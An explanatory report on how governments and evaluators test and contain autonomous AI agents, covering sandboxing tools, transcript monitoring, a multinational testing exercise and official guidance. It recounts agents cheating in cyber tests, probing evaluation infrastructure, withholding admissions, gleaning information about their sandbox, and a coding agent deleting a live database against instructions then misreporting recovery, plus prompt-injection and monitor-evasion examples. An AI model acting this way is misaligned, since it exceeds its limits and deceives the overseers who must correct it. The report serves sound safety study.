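# Testing and containing autonomous AI agents that behave unexpectedly: official guidance, incidents and adoption

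## What AI agents are and what testing and containing them means

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, which takes many steps towards a goal with little or no human direction. A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, whereas an agent runs commands, edits files, searches the web or sends messages itself, so its mistakes can affect other people's systems before anyone has read its output. Testing an agent means running it on set tasks and watching what it does. Containment means using technical and organisational measures to limit what an agent can reach and the damage it can do.

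Testing and containing AI agents became pressing in 2026, when agents under test acted on real people and companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, had one such incident in its tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes it as one of several across the sector.

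### How an agent carries out a task

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a program that prints invoices but rounds some totals wrongly. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, would then run, and treats it as the core of every agent.

Software around the model first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which files the agent may change and when it must ask permission, the name of the current folder, and the programmer's request. The model's reply is either a final message or a request for a tool call, for example to open the file that computes totals. The model cannot open the file itself, so the surrounding software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The next reply might be a request to run the program's tests. If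 a test fails, the next two replies might be requests to change a line and run the tests again. The loop stops when a reply contains no tool call, only a message that the rounding now works. A single request from the programmer can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The prompt serves as the agent's working memory, and it grows at every step until it nears a fixed limit, called the context window. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter summary, so the model works partly from that summary late in a long task. Other agents also store memory and outside data separately.

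Permissions determine what an agent's tools may do. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions away from other systems. The prompt includes a note describing the sandbox, but the sandbox stays in place even if the model doesn't follow the note. The sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex supplies. Bolin explains that tools a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, so an agent "in a sandbox" may have tools that run outside it.

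Engineers call the software around the model a harness or scaffolding. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, uses "harness" for the layer that handles planning, tool use and the checking of outputs, and now treats that layer as a security matter in its own right. The Australian guidance *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) defines a testing harness more broadly, as the tools, controls, monitoring and infrastructure through which testers run and observe an agent. The transcript is the full record of a run, including every tool call and any visible reasoning. That reasoning, called the chain of thought, is text the model writes before it acts, and it may not reflect everything that drives the action.

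### Where unexpected behaviour comes from

A task's scope is the set of systems and people an agent may interact with and the actions it may take. For the invoice fault, the scope is one program and its tests. An agent that emailed the customers who overpaid would be outside that scope, even though nobody would think to write an instruction against it. An unsanctioned action is any action outside the scope the operator intended, whether or not someone expressly forbade it.

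Agents sometimes behave unexpectedly because the instruction is at fault. An agent told to "make the tests pass" can do so by deleting the failing test. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which ASD wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. The agent might switch off security updates because they force restarts. This is usually called specification gaming, which means that the agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose.

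A misconfigured environment can cause the same surprise even when the instruction is clear. For example, someone might leave a password for the live customer database in the programmer's folder, and the agent might use it to check its totals. ASD describes more ordinary cases that probably cause more trouble, such as a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings, or a permission that the system checks only at start-up.

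Outsiders can also manipulate an agent, because whatever a tool returns goes into the prompt next to the operator's instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger plants commands in a web page or bug report, and the model may follow them when the agent opens it. ASD gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

In the remaining case, the instruction is clear, the environment works as designed and nobody has interfered, but the model still goes beyond its limits in pursuing its task. The programmer told the agent to stay in one folder, but the cause of the fault was in another team's code, and the agent changed that code. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) calls this a failure of alignment, using "alignment" to mean whether a model reliably acts as intended, "including respecting the limits it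 has been given". An operator can rewrite an instruction or close a gap in a sandbox, but a model's alignment depends mostly on whoever trained it.

Real cases mix these causes, and official definitions draw the lines in different places. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by the US standards institute (NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and cyber security agency (CISA), calls advanced AI agents "super intelligence agents". It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Under this definition, an agent that exploits a human configuration error can still cause a control incident, but prompt injection does not count, because the three agencies treat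 an attacker's planted command as an instruction. ASD and its partners, by contrast, put prompt injection under "behaviour risks" together with specification gaming. Incident counts from different countries may therefore not be comparable.

The US agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the problem, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server unprompted. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause a control incident without any hacking.

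Deliberate misuse differs from all of these because a person intends the harm and the agent follows instructions. ASD gives the example of a malicious insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. It does what it was asked, so better alignment, in the sense of following instructions, would not help. Narrower permissions would help here and against most of the other causes, which partly explains why so much of the official guidance is about permissions.

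### Three questions that a test can ask

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model or agent can do or tends to do. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists dangerous capabilities, tendencies such as deceiving human operators, and the strength of safeguards as things to evaluate, and each calls for different tests.

Testers find out what an agent can do by setting it a hard task and giving it as much help as they can. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's heavy use of "capture the flag" exercises, which are scored automatically and require the agent to find a piece of data hidden in a target computer system. Larger exercises use a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing hacking or defence skills. Success proves that the agent has the ability, but an agent that fails might have succeeded with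 a better prompt or better tools. AISI conceded that its methods were still far from drawing out the most a model can do.

An agent's tendencies are harder to measure. The tester wants to know how the agent behaves when nobody has asked for anything dangerous, and has to read transcripts for steps the task did not call for. ASD and its partners warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. Researchers look for simulation awareness, a model's stated belief that its surroundings are simulated or a test. If a model writes "this is probably a test" and then behaves well, that is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. A model could also mistake a real system for a simulation and treat it with too little care.

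Testers can also check whether the controls around an agent, such as a sandbox, filter or monitor, work when the agent tries to bypass them. ASD recommends regularly testing whether an agent can get past communication barriers, monitors and human approval steps. NIST, NSA and CISA want both people and AI systems to attack the controls before anyone relies on them, but would use AI systems only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

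A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. An agent may be able to break out of a weak sandbox but do so in only one run out of a thousand. A sandbox that held for a hundred runs may have held because no agent tried to break out.

### Why testers switch safeguards off

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters, such as cyber classifiers, which block dangerous cyber activity by a model. If a protected model refuses a tester's request to break into a practice network, the tester learns very little about whether it has the skill to do so. That skill matters because a determined attacker might find a way round the refusal. AISI therefore lists getting past safeguards among its ordinary methods for measuring capability. AISI's *Incident Report* gives the same reason for testing under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open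 internet and some safety filters disabled. AISI gave its agents internet access because an attacker would have it.

In such a test, testers remove protections at the model and at the network, then tell the agent to hack. The agent may use the same commands to break into the practice server, which is its assignment, as it would to break into a real one, which would be an incident. With the filters off, the environment has to ensure that the agent reaches only the right target. *Securing AI testing environments* accordingly cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI similarly concluded from its own incident that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A fully sealed network is safer but less realistic, so the tester learns less about what an attacker with a live connection could do.

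### The layers of containment

Written limits are the first measure and the weakest. Both the American and the Australian guidance advise operators to state plainly what an agent may do and what it must not do. Plain wording makes the limits less ambiguous but does not prevent a model from violating them.

Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox, separate from anything important. NIST, NSA and CISA favour single-use infrastructure, so that an agent cannot store anything there for a later run, and limiting communication between agents to intended channels. ASD adds that an isolated agent should have no write access to logs, so that it cannot alter the record of its own actions.

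Most tasks need some connection to the outside, which network limits control. A strict limit uses an allowlist, so the agent can reach only the addresses on the list, through a gateway that someone monitors. An agent repairing the invoice program might need access to one site for software components, or to none.

Permissions follow the principle of least privilege, so an agent gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. This calls for credentials that expire when the task ends and a new check at each sensitive action. ASD would also bar agents from changing their own privileges.

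Monitoring tracks what an agent does within its other limits. ASD and its partners recommend recording tool calls, memory and reasoning as well as final outputs, and flagging any difference between what an agent says it will do and what it does. They acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can watch, that the logs are long and repetitive, and that some tools operate outside the monitor's view.

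A person should approve actions that could do serious damage or are hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records, before the agent takes them. ASD says that designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need approval. But if too many actions need approval, the agent is no longer worth using.

Operators turn to shutdown and recovery when the other measures have failed. They need a quick way to stop an agent and revoke its credentials, and *Securing AI testing environments* tells them to test the emergency procedure in advance. Recovery means returning systems to a known good state. NIST, NSA and CISA add the condition that operators verify and strengthen the containment before the agent runs again. Some actions, such as sending an email to a stranger, can't be undone.

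No layer is reliable alone, and the American agencies ask designers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. On that assumption, an agent will eventually use a hole in its sandbox that nobody has noticed.

### Who tests, advises and decides

A developer is an organisation that builds a model, and a deployer is one that puts an agent to use. A bank that runs a purchased agent on its own records is a deployer. It controls the agent's permissions and approval steps but has little influence over how the model behaves.

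A safety institute, such as AISI, is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and publishes methods and guidance. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute funds research, runs joint tests with foreign counterparts and advises developers and users. It has also published guidance on agent containment by researchers at two Canadian institutions, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*. In October 2026 the British and Canadian governments renewed their institutes' commitment to work together and explore coordinated evaluations, as the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced.

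Cyber security agencies such as ASD and CISA approach AI agents from the perspective of network defence. ASD and its partners argue that organisations should handle agents within their existing security frameworks, because an agent is still software running on hardware.

Independent evaluators outside government also test models, but developers are wary of giving them the access they need. The British defence think tank RUSI wants a shared governance framework for this access. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* lists intellectual property theft and model manipulation among the dangers the framework would have to address.

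Safety institutes also depend mostly on companies' voluntary cooperation. The UK government said at the outset that its institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The institute's channels for exchanging information with companies were voluntary, and it works with developers to test their models before release. The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are also voluntary.

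## How institutes tested and isolated agents up to July 2026

AISI began testing frontier models, the most capable of their time, in November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A common early method was to ask a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. Such tests need no sandbox because nobody runs anything the model writes. By May 2024 AISI was also testing agents, along with cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and the strength of safeguards. It had also publicly released Inspect, the software it uses to build and run evaluations. AISI and its American counterpart then jointly tested models before deployment, and reported results on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December.

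Whoever wrote a test was still responsible for isolating the agent. Every new cyber evaluation needed its own sandbox, scripts and connection between agent and model. AISI said this repetitive work took up development time and made results hard to reproduce. It probably weakened security too, since each sandbox built by hand is another chance to leave a security gap.

### The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit

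In August 2025 AISI released a common set of sandboxes, introduced in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. It had found existing products too rigid. For example, some ran Python code securely but blocked the agent's access to the internet or the file system, and an agent on a long task may need both.

The toolkit runs the model's commands in a sandbox, separate from the model. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in each command the model requests, so evaluators can switch sandboxes without rewriting the test. AISI also considers this design more secure because Inspect initiates everything that happens inside the sandbox.

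The toolkit's accompanying protocol classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can call and whether it can run code. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping the sandbox or compromising the computer that runs it. Network isolation controls which outside systems the model can reach, including the internet. An evaluator can be strict on one axis and relaxed on another. For example, a data analysis test requires code execution but not network access.

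Evaluators can choose between three plugins. Docker Compose is the easiest to start with. It runs containers, which are closed-off compartments that share the host's operating system. The Kubernetes plugin manages larger groups of containers and starts or stops them as demand changes. For high-risk evaluations, AISI offers Proxmox, which gives the agent a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

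To match a configuration to a task, the evaluator works out what the agent must be able to do on each axis and what could go wrong there. More capable models and higher stakes require stronger isolation. AISI leaves the decision to the senior person responsible and the technical lead, who decide case by case. AISI's Engineering Playbook of June 2026, a guide to its whole testing infrastructure, kept the principle of matching containment to risk. This requires forecasting the risk, which AISI admitted is hard. Nobody knows beforehand which tools a model will need, how well it will use them or whether it will pursue misaligned goals.

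Isolation also depends on small choices in the settings. In *Sandboxing*, Inspect's documentation as it stood in late 2026, AISI explains that the Docker settings Inspect generates automatically cut a container off from every network. Custom settings replace these entirely, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default, so an evaluator who writes custom settings has to turn network access off again. Even then, the setting covers only what runs inside the container. A web search tool runs outside it and stays online, the same gap that Bolin pointed out in Codex.

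In August 2025, AISI said its main concern was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, though it was also running more tests designed to measure whether an agent could escape. It treated unprompted attacks by a misaligned model on its sandbox as a future problem, and was researching defences against them. It also said that sandboxed agents "may" in future try to get at Inspect's own code. By late 2026 AISI had become less trusting, and was telling Inspect users that restricted user rights would not reliably contain an adversarial model in a container.

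The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, adopted Inspect early with AISI's help, as did two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research. Apollo replaced its own evaluation framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR built its testing platform on Inspect. Shared software gets more scrutiny than software a single team writes for itself, but a wrong assumption in its design affects everyone who uses it.

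### A joint exercise in nine languages

In 2025 a group of governments tried to work out together how to judge whether an agent behaved well, a question that a good sandbox doesn't help answer. Their forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from all of these except the US, and focuses more on problems of method than on how the models scored.

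Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led one on cyber security, which included analyses of prompt variations and of bugs in the virtual machines.

For the fraud and leakage strand, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They gave the tasks to two agents, one running on a large closed model and the other on a smaller model with published weights. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent could pass only by refusing. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file with a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a third party. To pass, the agent had to ignore that instruction without refusing the user's task. Some of the leakage tasks contained no attack, but a careless agent could still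 expose sensitive information. In one, the user asked the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password.

All the tools were simulated, so transfers in the test moved no real money. This made the test less realistic but prevented mistakes from affecting real banks or people.

The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. The smaller one passed between 14% and 35%, averaging 23%. In an earlier exercise with conversational tasks, the best results were around 99%. Seah and colleagues take this as a sign that safety is harder to achieve in agents than in chatbots, though they caution that the models and topics differed. The scoring also weakens the comparison, because in the tasks with a trap, an agent failed whether it leaked the password or couldn't use its tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in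 English ended in some failure of execution, so the pass rates reflect competence as well as safety. Each combination of model and language also ran only once, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

The institutes also tested whether an AI model can do the grading. Two further models judged the same runs as human graders who knew the languages. The stronger judge disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the weaker one in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than the human graders. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless. In another, a judge noted that the agent had begun to carry out the task, but still recorded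 an "outright refusal".

Human graders were not fully reliable either. They disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some gave unclear cases a pass or fail, while others preferred to mark them as impossible to assess. Seah and colleagues recommend that evaluators settle such cases before testing and write down what would count as a pass.

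Agents expected the simulated tools to work like the real ones and stumbled when they didn't. A simulated GitHub search, for example, rejected standard GitHub search syntax. In at least seven English runs, two with the larger model and five with the smaller, the agent appeared to notice that it was in a simulation. In one of these runs, the agent created a fake identity and an application for a US social security number as asked, and added that people should use such simulations "responsibly and ethically". A grader can't tell whether it would have done the same for a real fraudster. Seah and colleagues conclude that the agent's steps deserve as much attention as its result, since unsafe reasoning can precede a harmless outcome.

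South Korea's institute tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, changes the results. It ran the larger model five times at each of eleven temperatures and found no significant difference. That is mildly reassuring about the single runs in the main exercise, although the two fallible judges graded these runs.

### What the network had agreed by its Seoul meeting

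NAAIMES members met in San Diego at the end of 2025, and in February 2026 AISI summarised the results in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed on basic practices: evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start, report their methods so that others can repeat the test, estimate uncertainty, consider different languages, and check transcripts even when money is short. They had not settled how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and surroundings, rather than the model alone, which is most of the difficulty with agents.

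The network finished its first best practice document in time for its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) mainly covers capability tests that software or another model can score. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists the intended readers as third-party evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

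NAAIMES advises evaluators who adjust prompts to bring out a model's best performance to split the test questions into separate sets. They explore by hand with two to five questions, tune the prompts on roughly 70% to 80% of the set, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. NAAIMES calls tuning prompts on the same questions used for the reported score one of the most common and most consequential mistakes. It also advises evaluators to record whether the model's safeguards were on or off, and why. To counter cheating, the network recommends careful sandboxing, automated scans of transcripts and "disabling internet access where not essential".

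Agentic evaluations and tests of what a model tends to do are out of scope, however. NAAIMES notes that many of the practices also apply to agentic evaluations, but refers readers elsewhere for sandbox configuration, the design of the software around the model and the reliability of agents. Singapore's institute took up the open question from February in a separate essay, which recommends realistic test environments, metrics for both the outcome and the way the agent reached it, and grading by a mix of rules, AI judges and people. AISI reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that members would work on further best practices after Seoul, "with particular attention given to agentic capabilities". In July 2026, ten governments had a common text on testing models that answer questions, but did not yet have one on testing agents.

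### How evaluators analyse transcripts

The network's advice on transcripts applies to agents, and by then several institutes were already doing what it recommended. AISI had been publishing on transcript analysis for agent tests since October 2025.

NAAIMES asks evaluators to save everything the model received and produced, and every interaction with its environment. If an AI judge graded the run, the judge's own log should be saved too. Evaluators also record the exact version of the model and of the test code, the company that served the model, and all the settings, because nobody can interpret or repeat a run without them. They label each log to separate trial runs from the ones that count, and start with a few small runs to check that the logging works.

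Someone then reads a selection of transcripts in full, starting with failed runs and odd results, because a score can't show whether an agent lacked the skill, misread the instruction, refused the task or had a broken tool. The reader sorts the findings into categories, which become the questions for an automated scan.

The simplest scanners search for fixed phrases, such as the ones models use when they refuse. Others are language models that read each transcript and answer a question about it, such as whether the agent cheated or mentioned being tested. Before relying on such a scanner, evaluators compare its answers with human labels on a representative sample and revise its instructions where the two differ. They may combine several scanners. People then check the important findings, and the evaluators decide whether to repeat part of the test.

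Evaluators can now get much of the software for this ready-made. The developer Meridian makes Inspect Scout, an open-source scanner for Inspect transcripts that AISI lists among Inspect's extensions. In early 2026, AISI published a step-by-step pipeline for using it. CAISI built its own AI tool to search its past evaluations for cheating. In October 2026, AISI added Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work, pick out what deserves a closer look and check their interpretation against the transcript.

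Institutes need automated scanning because there are too many runs for people to read. One AISI study of April 2026 had more than 600,000 runs, which would take one person almost thirty years of full-time work to read at five minutes each. But scanners produce false alarms, and these easily outnumber the real cases when the behaviour is rare. If an agent oversteps in one run out of a thousand and the scanner wrongly flags one in a hundred, about ten of every eleven flagged runs will be false alarms. Scanners also miss real cases, since a search for fixed phrases misses any other wording and a language model can pass runs it should flag, as the judge models in the joint exercise did. Those models are now old, so their exact error rates may not apply to newer scanners.

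Human readers are better than scanners at noticing behaviour that nobody thought to look for, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. If they read only the runs a scanner has flagged, they also miss problems in the runs it did not flag. Both can examine only what the log contains. A model may recognise a test without writing that down, and NAAIMES warns that the lack of such a remark does not prove the model was unaware.

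### What a sandboxed agent can find out

In April 2026 AISI reported an experiment with the open-source agent OpenClaw in *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* The researchers ran OpenClaw in a sandbox on AISI's research platform, with no outside network access except to the language models it needed. They told it to discover as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it.

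The agent learned AISI's name from references in the network settings and security certificates, and inferred an employee's full name from a username left in the configuration. It identified the cloud provider and the hardware, and worked out how AISI routes and authenticates its requests to models. One request returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had fine-tuned, which the agent used to reconstruct an accurate timeline of the institute's research themes.

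AISI strengthened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same information. For example, when AISI added an intermediary to hide its own addresses, the agent got around it and identified the institute.

The agent was following instructions, so the experiment is evidence of ability but does not measure how often an agent would search for such information unasked. As far as AISI reports, the agent stayed inside the sandbox. The ability still matters for containment because many of AISI's tests require access to websites and services that AISI does not control. An agent that knows an employee's name or the layout of the network could include that information in an ordinary request to one of them, either because a planted instruction told it to or through its own reasoning.

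The agent also concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, partly from what it already knew about AISI's work. A model that knows it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might deliberately underperform to look less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI notes that removing every clue may not help, because an unnaturally empty computer also suggests a test.

### What makes unsanctioned behaviour more or less common

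In much of the earlier work on misbehaving models, researchers searched for single cases in which a model did something alarming, such as deleting a message that proposed to shut it down. Critics replied that such searches don't show how common the behaviour is, and that the model might have misunderstood its instructions. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tried to go further by changing the situation one feature at a time and checking whether the behaviour changed with it.

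Their study for AISI covered 23 models in 11 test environments, each with 12 features that the researchers could switch on or off independently. They varied these features at random across the 600,000 runs, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each one raised or lowered the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. They also guarded against circular analysis, the error of using the same data both to find an effect and to measure it.

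Six of the features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a model that pursues goals of its own. They included a conflict between the model's goals and those of the people in the scenario, a threat to the model's continued operation, and whether anyone was monitoring it. The other six were non-strategic, such as the date of the scenario and an explicit instruction not to do anything people would disapprove of.

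On average, the strategic features accounted for about half of the changes in behaviour, and for most individual models they accounted for between 30% and 70%. In *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, AISI concludes that the alarming cases are partly a sign of genuine misalignment in those situations, but acknowledges that choosing different features might have changed the split. The effects of single features are therefore more informative. Giving the model an explicit goal, or suggesting that the humans wanted something else, multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% of runs to about 14%. Telling the model to avoid actions people would not want, or to consult them when in doubt, also had a relatively large effect.

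More capable models were no more strategic overall, though there was some evidence that they reacted more strongly to a conflict of goals. AISI doesn't know why. A conflict might lead a model to work against the humans, or it might just draw its attention to the option of deleting the message.

The rate of misbehaviour a tester measures applies to a model in a particular setting with particular instructions, so a deployer who rewrites the instructions may get a different rate. An explicit instruction is easy to add and evidently worth including, since it made unsanctioned actions rarer in these experiments, though it did not prevent them entirely.

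### Cheating in AISI's cyber tests

In July 2026 AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which presents evidence from its own routine capture-the-flag exercises. These exercises allow hacking only within a scope and a set of rules. AISI counted an agent as cheating when it left the scope or broke a rule to reach the goal by a route the task was not meant to allow. Nobody had prompted the agents to cheat.

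AISI tested three OpenAI models and two from Anthropic, which CyberScoop lists as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. All five sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, which would mean GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of them.

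The agents searched the internet for solutions, probed the evaluation software for the answer, and attacked or tried to gain extra permissions on systems that were not the target, including the one they were running on. Some tried several of these in a single run. More capable agents were not clearly more or less likely to do these things, and AISI suspects that each developer's training methods matter more.

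To find these cases, AISI had a language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and label both single steps and whole runs. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms. To estimate how much it missed, they tested it on cheating that people had already identified. They treat the resulting rates as lower bounds.

When asked, the agents did not consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but considered it allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. The chain of thought did not reliably reveal cheating either. Models often wrote nothing about the cheating step, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely produced any reasoning at that point because it decides how much to write. In other runs, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it. CyberScoop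 wrote that the models will "deceive their own users". This goes further than AISI, which uses the word "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive.

In one case, AISI accidentally misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The agent kept trying and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI reported no damage or leak and tightened its systems afterwards, but acknowledged that the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure set-up.

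AISI reads transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. It can't be certain, because cheating that both the monitor and the readers missed would look like legitimate success. METR had already found that cheating significantly affected its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking for cheating also takes time, which evaluators may not have when developers release models in quick succession.

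### What evaluators still took for granted in mid-2026

Evaluators planned mostly for harm to their own systems, information and results. AISI built its toolkit mainly to prevent damage to infrastructure. The OpenClaw experiment dealt with leaks of AISI's information, and after the misconfigured task AISI secured its own systems. The cheating study warned that misbehaviour could do serious harm in deployment, but in testing it treated cheating chiefly as a threat to the accuracy of scores. Evaluators paid much less attention to the possibility that an agent allowed to use the internet could cause trouble for outsiders without escaping. The misconfigured task came close to this, since the agent had already run code on someone else's service.

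Evaluators also relied on finding problems afterwards. NAAIMES treats reading transcripts as part of debugging a test, which is reasonable if the worst outcome is a wrong number that can be corrected later, but too late if the agent has already acted on a real system. AISI learned of the attempt on its infrastructure through a security alert, and only because the agent had targeted a system that AISI was monitoring. An attempt on someone else's system would not have triggered an alert at AISI.

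AISI's cyber tasks relied partly on agents staying within a written scope, even though AISI had just found in its own study that five leading models broke theirs. Within days of publishing that study, AISI ran another cyber test with open internet access and without the developers' cyber classifiers.

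## Guidance for organisations that use agents, from 2025 to July 2026

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, as Nolan reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025). The customer was Jason Lemkin, whose company SaaStr runs an online community for software entrepreneurs. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the program. Lemkin had also told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). After the deletion, the agent told him that the data was gone for good. He restored an earlier version anyway and got the data back, as Vanlightly recounted in a blog post.

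Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. No barrier separated development work from live data. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent had the access it needed to violate it. If the agent had been working on a copy of the data, it could still have ignored the instruction, but it would not have destroyed anything of value.

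The agent later described its actions as "a catastrophic error in judgment", but this is poor evidence of what went wrong because the agent had also given Lemkin false information about recovering his data.

A few days later, Vanlightly came across a similar case, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out. Neither case involved an attacker or a test of dangerous capabilities. In 2026 several governments published advice for organisations that use agents in their ordinary work, often with models they did not build.

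### The five-country guidance

On 1 May 2026, six agencies from the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the document the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agentic AI.

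ASD and its partners define an agentic AI system as one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. Unlike earlier systems, they act autonomously, pursue goals, make long-term plans and can work towards objectives that nobody has fully specified. For example, an agent told to "minimise downtime for this server" chooses how to do it.

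The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate them mostly with invented scenarios.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. In the scenario, a company lets an agent handle purchasing approvals and messages to suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can now change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, because the logs record these actions as the normal work of a trusted agent. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into misusing its own permissions.

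Design and configuration risks arise from how an organisation sets up the system. For example, a company connects an outside scheduling component to its customer-support agent without properly reviewing what it is allowed to do. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent still relies on permissions it checked at start-up. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach the ones that handle billing and refunds.

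Behaviour risks include specification gaming and deception. For example, an agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, or conceal a vulnerability it has found.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. A small flaw in how several agents divide up their work can make them replan and pass tasks around until the system runs short of resources. Some agents may then produce false outputs that others accept as true, and one may pick a malicious tool.

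Accountability risks arise when an organisation can't trace an action to its cause. If several agents each do a small part of the work of approving a payment, and the payment is wrong, the organisation may not be able to tell which agent made the mistake or who is responsible for it.

Real failures often belong to several categories. Replit's agent, for example, had access it did not need, ran in a set-up that failed to protect live data, and went against an instruction.

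### The agencies' main controls

The agencies make more than a hundred recommendations, arranged by stage from design to operation. They do not rank the recommendations, so a small business has to work out which matter most.

Many of the recommendations extend ordinary access control to agents. Each agent should have its own identity, backed by cryptographic keys, and an entry in a register. Systems should refuse any agent not on the register. The agencies also recommend giving agents separate roles, so that, for example, one agent reads and another acts. An instruction planted in a document would then have to get past the reading agent before it could cause any action.

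Several agents should agree before an action with moderate stakes, and a person should also approve any action with high stakes. Agreement between agents is probably worth less when they run on the same model, since they may make the same mistake. An agent should stop and refer the situation to a person when it is uncertain. If an agent behaves unexpectedly, the system should automatically restrict its permissions. The system should also quarantine any request to delete logs until someone has reviewed it.

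Organisations should start with narrow access and little autonomy, extend both in phases, and reduce them again after failures. They should not rely on tests alone to justify expanding access or autonomy faster. The agencies warn that existing security evaluations for agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

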